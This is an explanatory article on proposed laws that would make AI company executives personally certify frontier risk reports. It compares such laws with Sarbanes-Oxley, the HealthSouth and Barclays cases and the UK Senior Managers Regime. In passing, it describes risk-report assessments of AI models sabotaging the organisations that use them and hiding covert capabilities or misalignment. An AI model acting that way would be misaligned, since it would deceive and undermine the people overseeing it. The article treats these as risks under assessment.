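# Personal Executive Certification of AI Risk Reports

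## What an executive would sign, and why fines on the company may not be enough

Personal executive certification of AI risk reports is a proposed legal duty under which a named officer of an AI company would sign a statement about the company's risk report and be personally liable if the statement misleads. In the report, the developer describes the severe harms its models could cause, how likely those harms are and what it has done about them. The duty would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, which recent US laws and bills identify by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Executives in other industries already have similar duties. Chief executives and finance chiefs of US listed companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and senior managers of British banks are personally accountable for their part of the business.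 The penalties under discussion for AI include prison, fines, a ban from the industry and loss of pay.

### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a typical case. It was the first report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for catastrophic risk. Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The report covers four dangers: a model sabotaging the organisation that uses it, automated research that speeds up technology faster than society can adjust, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with novel ones. For each danger, Anthropic describes the route to harm, the models concerned, their capabilities and the safeguards in place. It then gives a rating and considers both marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the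 risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anthropic rated the risks in words rather than numbers. It judged sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It also judged that its continued development and deployment of AI pass a societal cost-benefit test.

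The ratings depend on a good deal of argument. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case on misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the length of Anthropic's report at 186 pages and notes that it describes the situation on 15 July, a month before it came out. A signature on the whole document would therefore cover facts that someone can check, such as which filters were running, estimates that nobody can check directly, and a view on whether the company's work is worth its risks.

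### Why a developer might understate the risk

The most direct motive to understate risk comes from the developers' own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Nine also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. A test result just above a threshold can delay a product, while one just below it has no consequences for the company. California's SB 53 gives these thresholds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it.

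The developer also writes the thresholds, so it can stay under one by rewording it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons before the August report. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the framework voluntary and lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. A developer can have good reasons to revise a badly drafted rule. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable, and worried that the biological one now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. If a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way around it.

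Release dates also matter. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a month of extra testing would take up more than a quarter of that time.

A company that sells shares also has a motive to play down risks, to protect its share price. But securities law encourages disclosure, because a company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus invites lawsuits, so companies freely list dangers as things that could happen. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market flotation in autumn 2026 that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A rating in a risk report is more awkward, because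 it commits the company to a view of how likely the danger is.

A motive does not prove that anyone has shaded a report. The closest thing to a documented case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, says that in this version Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the July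 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it is hard to call it false, but it did not tell readers how unsure the company was that the speed-up was below 2.

A report can also be wrong when nobody has lied. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters, which block requests for help with weapons, among the protections behind its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations, and it downgraded its February verdict. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. No one has shown that the people who wrote the February report knew of the gap.

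Anthropic published that failure itself. In the same report, it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Voluntary reports can therefore reveal bad news when a company chooses to include it. The argument for a legal duty is that another developer might leave it out, and the law usually fines companies that mislead.

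A fine can take no more than the company owns, so a developer whose model could cause damage worth many times its assets has no financial reason to worry about the damage it could never pay for. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than any industry could compensate for, and US law caps liability at the insurance available to the industry.

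### The four parts of a certification duty

Fines on the company may not be enough, which is why some people are interested in penalizing individuals. To create such a penalty, a legislature has to decide who signs, what the signer states, which state of mind the law punishes, and what the penalty is.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Northgate is about to release a model. In its risk report, Northgate rates the chance that the model could help a novice produce a known biological agent as "very low". Northgate ran three trials. In two of them, novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. In the third, they did much better. The testing team left the third trial out of the report because two of the participants turned out to have laboratory training. The chief executive received a one-page summary with the line "one run excluded on quality grounds".

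Whoever signs is personally answerable under the law. The head of testing knows about the third trial, but she may have no power to delay the release, and the company can replace her. The chief executive can delay the release but has read only one line about the trial, so she will probably want signed assurances from her staff before she signs. Some developers already have an officer between the two. At Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer.

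Whether a certification is false depends on what the signer states. Biologists could argue for years over whether "The risk is very low" is true. "I believe the risk is very low" is false only if the signer doubts it. "This report includes every test result that bears on its ratings" is false at Northgate if the third trial bears on the rating at all, even if the rating turns out to be right. "The company followed its published safety policy" may well be true, provided the policy lets the team discard a flawed trial. The law would also have to specify which document the executive certifies. Anthropic notes in its February report that it meets the requirements of SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks, so a duty to certify only the documents required by that law might not cover the risk report.

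The level of fault the law requires for punishment can range from none to deliberate wrongdoing. In the examples below, the chief executive has signed the statement that the report includes every relevant result.

| Mental state | Meaning | Example at Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The statement is false; the signer's state of mind does not matter | The testing team hid the third trial so well that she could not have found it |
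| Negligence (carelessness) | The signer did not know, but a reasonable person in the post would have found out | She read "one run excluded" and never asked what the run had found |
| Recklessness | The signer saw a serious risk that the statement was false and signed anyway | A scientist warned her that the third trial might change the rating, and she signed without looking at it |
| Knowledge | The signer knew the statement was false | She had read the results of the third trial and knew the report omitted them |
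| Wilfulness | The signer knew it was false and meant to break the rule | Her lawyers told her the law required the third trial, and she ordered the team to remove it |

In US criminal law, "wilful" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though courts interpret the word differently in some statutes. Perjury, the crime of wilfully swearing to something material that one does not believe true, is near the bottom of the table.

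The mental state the law requires also affects how people behave before anyone signs. If the law punishes only knowledge, the chief executive is safer when nobody tells her about the third trial, and her staff will soon realize this. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance carried on. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as if she knew it, but a prosecutor then has to prove the avoidance. A negligence standard removes the advantage of not knowing, but it also punishes honest people who missed something.

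The proof required depends on the penalty. Prison requires a criminal trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a prosecutor with a one-line summary as evidence would probably not charge Northgate's chief executive. A regulator usually needs less proof to impose a civil fine or a ban, and a board recovering a bonus may not need to show any fault, depending on how the rule is drafted. The penalty also affects who bears it, because the company may be able to reimburse the executive for a fine, but she would have to serve a prison sentence herself.

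### Liability for harm, release decisions and audits

If Northgate's chief executive signed with the state of mind that the law punishes, she broke the duty on the day she signed, even if nobody ever misuses the model. Liability for harm, by contrast, requires someone to have suffered a loss and to trace it to the company, and what the company wrote beforehand may not matter. Kierans and colleagues give the example of nuclear operators, who remain liable for damage that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. If a disaster followed an honest report, the company would face claims, but the signer would not be liable. The gap in Anthropic's filters is an intermediate case. An officer who had certified the February report in good faith would have broken no duty that depends on knowledge, but under a negligence standard a regulator could ask why she had not checked that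 the filters were on.

Certifying a risk report is separate from approving a release. A chief executive could truthfully certify a report that rates the risk as high and release the model the next day, unless another rule prohibited it. The duty to certify can also apply to internal models. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which is stronger than the models the company sells and which it does not plan to release. If the report understated the danger of using Model 2 inside the company, a certification would be misleading even though no customer ever used the model.

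Finally, certification differs from an audit. An auditor from outside the team that produced the report examines the evidence and gives her own opinion. A certifying officer vouches for her own company's account, with access that outsiders rarely get and an interest in the outcome that an auditor should not have. Frontier AI companies have outside reviewers, but they have a weaker position than financial auditors. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, but the voluntary arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to change the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review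 or cut any part of it, although it made no redactions.

METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders got METR's conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A certifying officer would have seen the redacted evidence or could have demanded it. This access is the main thing a signature offers that an outside review currently does not.

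A company can also have an internal audit team check whether its controls work and report to the board. The team's findings could give an executive better grounds for signing. Gomez and colleagues found that developers mostly commission outside tests of particular models and safeguards. They saw little evidence of anyone checking company-wide controls or compliance with the safety policies. An executive who signed today would be relying mostly on her own staff for those matters.

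## Certifying that a report is true under Sarbanes-Oxley

The main American precedent for having executives personally certify AI risk reports is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, WorldCom, a telephone company, and several other large firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers to Corporate Fraud*, the scandals cost shareholders trillions of dollars. The Act applies to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Their chief executives and finance chiefs must certify those reports under two provisions, sections 302 and 906.

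### Why Congress required two certifications

The Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002) explains that before 2002, officers had to sign the SEC's forms and a majority of directors had to sign the annual report, but they did not have to attest that the contents were accurate or complete. A chief executive could later say that he had left the numbers to his accountants. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom claimed at his trial that he had not known of his subordinates' fraud, but the jury convicted him.

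In June 2002 the SEC proposed a certification rule, and soon afterwards it ordered the top executives of the 947 largest companies to certify their latest annual reports and later filings. Congress made certification a statutory duty at the end of July.

Section 302, in the part of the Act on corporate responsibility, directs the SEC to write a rule that places a continuing duty on officers. The SEC enforces this rule through civil cases. Section 906 belongs to a package of changes to criminal law that also raised the maximum sentence for mail and wire fraud from 5 years to 20. It allows prosecutors to charge an officer who lies in a certification with a crime.

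### The six statements in section 302

Section 302 of the Act requires each officer to make six statements in every quarterly and annual report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put this requirement into effect, forbids officers to change the wording of the statements, even if the change seems trivial.

The officer first certifies that she has reviewed the report. The SEC estimated that reading a foreign company's annual report and thinking critically about it would take five extra hours. The chief executive of Northgate, the hypothetical developer described earlier, had only a one-page summary, so she could not truthfully have certified even this part.

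Next she certifies that, based on her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule on omissions would matter most at Northgate, because a report on two reassuring trials could mislead without containing a false sentence. But the words "based on her knowledge" protect a chief executive who never learned the third trial's results.

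In the third statement, she certifies that, to her knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. The SEC reads this as requiring more than compliance with accounting rules. A company can apply every rule correctly and still give investors a distorted picture through the policies it chooses or the explanations it leaves out.

In the fourth statement, the officers certify that they are responsible for internal controls, the procedures by which a company gathers and checks its information. They certify that they have designed the controls so that people inside the company will tell them about anything material, evaluated whether the controls work, and reported their conclusions. The statute required this evaluation within the 90 days before the report, and the SEC later moved the date to the end of the reporting period.

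Congress did not qualify this fourth statement with "based on the officer's knowledge", so an officer who signs it without having set up a way for bad news to reach her has made a false statement about her own conduct, even if she sincerely believed the report. This partly removes the advantage of not knowing about problems. Northgate's chief executive would have had to vouch for the process that reduced the third trial to "one run excluded on quality grounds". A similar duty at Anthropic might have led someone to check whether the bioweapon filters were running on all traffic before the February report relied on them. The gap in coverage had by then lasted about nine months.

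Fifth, the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. This gives people outside the executive team the information they need to challenge the report. Finally, the officers state whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation, including any corrections of weaknesses.

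If misconduct leads to a correction of the accounts, section 304 separately requires the two officers to repay certain bonuses and share profits.

### The criminal certification in section 906

Section 906, a shorter provision in the criminal title of the U.S. Code, requires the same two officers to attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements. The officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting provisions of securities law and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

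An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If she does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who is merely careless commits neither. If wilfulness means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, there is little difference between the two offences, because few executives who knowingly signed a false certificate could plausibly claim that they thought it was legal.

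A law on AI risk reports could easily repeat a drafting problem in Sarbanes-Oxley. The promise that the report "fully complies" has no materiality limit, so on a literal reading an officer could commit a crime by certifying a report despite knowing of a trivial breach. Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) doubted that prosecutors would try that reading or that courts would accept it, but could not rule it out. An AI developer's officer who certified full compliance with a long safety policy would have the same worry about every deadline the developer had missed under it.

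The other problem is that the criminal provision, though headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", penalizes only officers who sign falsely, not those who refuse to sign. To address this, Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, put a letter from the Justice Department into the Senate record. The department agreed with him that it could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to file the certification. A new statute could state a penalty for not signing, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to rely on other laws.

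### The Scrushy trial

The Justice Department prosecutes section 906 cases. The SEC enforces section 302 and only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not. It can seek fines, repayment of gains and a ban on serving as an officer of a listed company, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

In 2003, Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, became the first chief executive charged under the Act. According to JURIST's *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007), the SEC alleged that he directed HealthSouth to overstate its revenue by more than $2.6 billion between 1996 and 2002. The indictment, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, charged him with false certification and attempted false certification, as well as conspiracy, fraud and money laundering. Most of the alleged fraud took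 place before the certification duty began on 30 July 2002.

The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) lists 85 counts against Scrushy in November 2003 and 58 in a new indictment the following September. The jury decided 36 counts, one of which concerned certification. Five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, who did not testify. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

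Legal experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) mostly attributed the acquittal to the venue and Scrushy's local popularity. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, thought a jury with some business experience in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. That is a reason not to draw too much from one verdict. But the experts also pointed out that the certification charge depended on the rest of the case. Jurors who doubted that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud had no reason to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. Nobody disputed that he had vouched for the report, but his signature did not prove what he knew.

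Fifteen former executives who had worked under him pleaded guilty, including all five finance chiefs who testified, PBS reported on the day of the verdict. One of the five, Weston Smith, admitted to falsely certifying a financial report, conspiracy, and filing a false report with the SEC. He received 27 months in prison, according to CFO, a trade publication for finance executives. Michael Martin, another of the five, pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-HealthSouth CFO Sentenced* reports that he received 36 months at his third sentencing, after prosecutors appealed two lighter sentences, one of them seven days.

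Scrushy settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million in 2007, two years after his acquittal. The judgment in the SEC's case against Smith required him to give up about $6.9 million in gains and interest, but the SEC's *William T. Owens and Weston L. Smith* shows that it waived all but $1.5 million. Because of his sworn statements about his finances, it also imposed no civil penalty.

### How often the government enforces the certifications

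A full count of section 906 convictions is hard to find. The nearest figure covers the first five years and comes from the Corporate Fraud Task Force, a group of federal prosecutors and regulators. Plourd (2007) reported that the task force had convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three of the finance chiefs were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley, and those convictions may not all have been under section 906. The list also left out some of the best-known defendants, such as the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom.

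Prosecutors have had little need for section 906, because a prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false will usually have a fraud case. The same Act created a securities fraud offence with a maximum of 25 years in prison, and Plourd reports that this offence played a role in more than 50 cases. Congress also raised the maximum for criminal violations of the main securities statute to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, the same as the upper tier of section 906.

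Civil enforcement is better documented but almost as rare. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) studied more than two decades of SEC enforcement and found cases against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". They counted fewer than two dozen actions over false certifications from 2020 to 2024 in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). By comparison, the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone.

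Nearly all the certification claims were added to a fraud case. The Steinbergs argue that the SEC's rule covers negligence as well as intent, which would make it easier to enforce than a fraud law. The SEC has settled many claims on that basis. But it has never brought a case based solely on a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought just one based solely on a knowingly false one. Most of the defendants ran small companies.

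The Steinbergs attribute the shortage of successful cases to a deliberate choice by the SEC not to pursue executives of large companies for neglect. Treasury & Risk (2012) cites a legal columnist who blamed it partly on chiefs' reliance on certificates from lower-level staff. A drop in the number of executives signing false reports could explain only part of the shortage, because the SEC continued to bring fraud cases over company reports and to attach certification claims to them.

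This record is discouraging for AI because frontier developers are among the largest companies in the world, and regulators have hardly ever used the certification rule against companies that large. A law copied from section 302 would produce the same paperwork and internal controls, but holding executives personally liable would require a regulator more willing to enforce it.

### What AI developers' officers already certify

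The chief executives of Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta already sign these certifications. Anthropic's chief executive took on the same duty when the company went public in autumn 2026, because companies that sell shares to the public must file periodic reports with the SEC. The requirement does not apply to developers that remain private and do not file such reports.

For a listed developer, the certification covers the whole quarterly or annual report, including its discussion of business risks. The SEC wanted senior officers to vouch for material non-financial information too, so it created the broader category of "disclosure controls and procedures". These must capture information about "developments and risks that pertain to the issuer's businesses".

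Suppose a listed developer discovered a year-long gap in its bioweapon filters. Its controls should ensure that the people who decide what to disclose learn about the gap. If the next annual report warned only that safeguards "could fail", investors could argue that the company had presented an actual failure as a mere possibility. If the gap was material, an officer who knew about it and certified the report would risk liability.

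Securities law and AI safety differ on what counts as material. Securities law protects investors, who can lose no more than they paid for their shares. A disaster that bankrupts the developer costs them the same amount whether or not it also kills 100,000 people. Some safety failures would certainly matter to investors, because they could lead to lawsuits, a product ban or a loss of customers. But one unfavourable trial at Northgate might be vital to a public health official and too small to affect the share price.

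The certification also covers only periodic reports filed with the SEC. It does not cover a risk report that a developer posts on its website, or a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. The SEC's rule does not even require certification of current reports, which companies file when something important happens between quarterly reports. A developer could have its risk ratings certified by including them in its annual report, but it could also leave them out if investors did not need them.

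Officers can still be liable for lying on the website, because Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, can apply to any public statement connected with trading in the company's shares. The SEC or an investor would have to show that the statement was materially misleading and that whoever made it acted intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. But no named officer would have certified a document published there or the controls behind it.

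A share prospectus carries a different liability. When a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement that contains the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defence, but its directors and the officers who signed can avoid liability if they prove that they made a reasonable investigation and reasonably believed the statements were true.

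The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of the one in Scrushy's trial. Anthropic's signatories could not defend a false statement in their prospectus merely by saying that nobody had told them the truth. They would have to show what they did to find out. But section 11 compensates people who bought shares and lost money, not people harmed by the model, and the damages cannot exceed what the buyers paid in the offering.

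| Document | Personal certification under Sarbanes-Oxley | Liability if the document misleads on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly or annual report | Yes, under both sections | SEC action for a false certification; fraud claims; prison for knowing falsehood |
| Current report filed between quarters | No, though disclosure controls must cover it | Fraud claims and other SEC enforcement |
| Prospectus and registration statement | No | Damages to buyers unless the signer proves a reasonable investigation |
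| Separate risk report or system card | No | Fraud claims if it misleads investors on something material |

### Proposals for a Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

The idea of extending executive certification from accounts to safety predates the current debate about AI. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) urged Congress to consider a similar requirement for aircraft manufacturers. The appeal is that a chief executive who must certify safety has a personal reason to ask her engineers about it.

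The fullest attempt to apply the Act to AI is a preprint, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026). It argues that AI developers work under the conditions that produced the accounting scandals: they know far more than outsiders, they profit from favourable reports, and nobody has to check what they publish. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, all taken from the original Act. It would also require disclosure of features that make a system seem human, and ban shifting blame to an AI system by treating it as a legal person. Much of its evidence concerns chatbot users who came to harm, including by suicide, so it mainly targets misleading claims about products already on sale. A law on catastrophic risk would have to deal with predictions of harms that have not yet occurred.

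Other proposals borrow different parts of financial regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed outside organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by pointing out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. According to a contributor to Lawfare, Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, have instead backed bodies modelled on FINRA, through which US brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. These plans concern who would check the developers, and Congress could add a requirement for personal executive certification to any of them.

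There is a good case for combining executive certification with an outside audit. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, describes financial audits as reviews of management's certified claims about its controls and figures. Without an outside auditor, those claims may go untested until something goes badly wrong.

The analogy fails on measurement, because AI risk has no equivalent of accounting's extensive rules on when a sale counts as revenue and what a company may record as an asset. Two competent accountants can still disagree about an estimate, but both could have established that HealthSouth had not earned the money it reported. When a company corrects its accounts, it concedes that the earlier figures were wrong. But when METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a warning threshold, outsiders had no common standard by which to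 force a correction.

A false risk report is also less likely than a false financial report to be exposed over time. A company that invents profits tends to run short of cash eventually, which reveals the lie. But a developer that understates the chance of a disaster may go years without one, and its report will look accurate throughout.

Parts of section 302 could work without a common measure of risk. An officer can certify that she read the whole report, that she set up a way for unfavourable test results to reach her and that she told the board about known safeguard failures. Investigators could check each claim against emails, logs and minutes. A promise that the report "fairly presents" the risk would be much harder to enforce until developers and regulators agree on which tests to run, how to count the results and what each rating means.

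## Answering for part of the business under the UK Senior Managers Regime

Under the British rules for financial firms, a manager is liable for a part of the business, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley makes an officer liable for a document. If a bank breaks a rule in the area she runs, the regulator can ask what she did to prevent it, whether or not she signed anything. For AI, a similar rule would shift disputes from whether a risk rating was right to whether the person in charge of the assessment did her job properly.

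The regime's official name is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It began on 7 March 2016 (Muscutt, 2016, *New offence of "Reckless management of a bank" comes into force*), first covering banks and later most of the financial industry. "Certification" here means a firm's yearly check that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, not the signing of reports. Two regulators run the regime: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave towards customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

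### How a manager becomes responsible for an area

A regulator must approve a person before she takes up one of a firm's top posts. According to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*, this rule applies to any role the regulator has listed as a "controlled function". The regulator looks mainly at her honesty, competence and financial soundness.

The firm must also write a statement of responsibilities that sets out what she will be in charge of. The regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that a firm has to give to named senior managers, such as responsibility for its policies against financial crime, so the firm can't leave out the awkward subjects. Banks also keep a map of how all the responsibilities fit together, which makes it less likely that a problem will be no manager's responsibility.

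This paperwork settles in advance who is responsible for a problem, so investigators don't have to work it out years later. A senior manager will struggle to argue that the problem was someone else's responsibility, though she can still argue that she handled it sensibly.

Conduct rules also require nearly everyone at a firm to act with integrity, use due skill and care, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers have further duties to control their area effectively, see that it complies with the rules, and supervise the people they delegate to.

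A senior manager must also disclose any information of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if the regulator hasn't asked for it. Under its guidance, the FCA considers whether she should have assumed that the information was important to the regulator, and whether she made reasonable enquiries before deciding not to report it. If AI developers had been subject to such a rule, an officer who discovered that bioweapon filters had been off for months could not have waited for the next scheduled report.

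### The duty of responsibility

The duty that ties a manager to her area is in section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. A regulator has to establish four things:

- She was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

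The reasonable-steps test is a negligence standard, so ignorance of the breach does not protect a manager who should have found out. But she isn't liable merely because something went wrong. The regulator can fine or ban her but cannot send her to prison.

What counts as reasonable depends on the job. The FCA's guidance on the conduct rules, which use a similar objective standard, refers to the care a manager took over the information she had, whether her conclusion was reasonable, the size and complexity of the business, and what she knew or should have known about the regulator's concerns. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, under one of these rules over a failed IT migration there.

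### The reversed burden of proof

The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* originally went further, making a senior manager guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a rule in her area, unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had strongly recommended this reversal of the burden of proof, and the government and both regulators had supported it (Venkata, 2016, *A change of heart*).

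In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury dropped the reversed burden of proof. It was planning to extend the regime to the whole financial industry, including mortgage brokers and consumer lenders, and wanted one duty that applied to everyone. Regulation Tomorrow's *Extending the senior managers regime to all FSMA authorised persons* (2015), a legal blog's summary of the Treasury paper, notes that the underlying obligation stayed the same and only the burden moved. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* made the change from 10 May 2016, the day the last parts of section 66A came into force, so no case was decided under the reversed burden.

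The change matters most when the records are poor. Suppose a manager says she asked about a worrying test result and a colleague reassured her, but neither made a note. She would probably lose under the 2013 wording because she could not prove it, whereas under the present wording the regulator will probably lose unless it has other evidence that she never asked. A reversed burden would give AI executives a strong reason to keep records, but it would also expose honest executives whose only fault was bad record-keeping, and some good candidates might refuse the job.

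### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Prison is possible only for a separate offence, under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years. A senior manager commits it if she takes or agrees to a decision about how the business is run, or fails to take steps she could have taken to prevent one, and the decision causes the institution to fail. She must have been aware at the time that the decision might cause the failure, and her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. According to the official commentary on the Act, the offence applies only to UK banks, building societies and investment firms that the PRA regulates.

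The section 36 offence would be a poor model for risk reports. It punishes a decision only after a disaster, and the prosecutor has to show that the decision caused it. A bank manager who takes an outrageous gamble commits no offence if the gamble pays off. Under a similar offence for AI developers, someone who concealed a warning could not be convicted unless the model went on to cause the harm described in the warning. Even then, prosecutors might have trouble proving that a decision made at one meeting caused the catastrophe.

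### Jes Staley and the letter to the FCA

The case closest to a false AI risk report concerns a letter about James "Jes" Staley's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley was chief executive of Barclays from December 2015 to October 2021. In August 2019, after press reports about the two men's links, the FCA asked the bank's chairman, Nigel Higgins, for an assurance that the board had looked into the matter and was comfortable.

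Barclays replied on 8 October in a letter that its general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted and Higgins sent. Barclays told the FCA that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". But the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) recounts that Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment on 28 October 2015.

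Staley approved the letter, though he neither wrote nor signed it. According to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the judgment of the court that reheard the case, Hoyt emailed him the draft on 6 October and asked him to confirm that the language was "fair and accurate". They spoke the next day for about five minutes. Hoyt said that the wording seemed right to him, given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley said that it was fine and suggested only one change, to the tense of a verb in another paragraph.

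The FCA learned the truth only because Staley's former employer, JPMorgan, came forward a month later. The regulator then compelled the bank to produce the emails, which numbered more than 1,200.

In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,800 and ban him from senior posts in the industry. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, where he argued that he had understood the letter to answer only whether he had known about Epstein's crimes, that "contact" meant meetings in person, and that he had relied on the general counsel. On 26 June 2025 the Upper Tribunal rejected these arguments. It found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and might mislead the FCA, so he had acted recklessly and without integrity. He had also broken the rules on openness and disclosure.

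The tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92. The FCA calculates such fines as a percentage of income, and it had counted deferred shares that Staley expected to receive. Barclays later cancelled those shares, so the tribunal excluded them. It kept a 10% increase for the penalty regulators had imposed on him in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put the ban and the fine into effect on 23 July, almost six years after Barclays' 2019 letter to the FCA.

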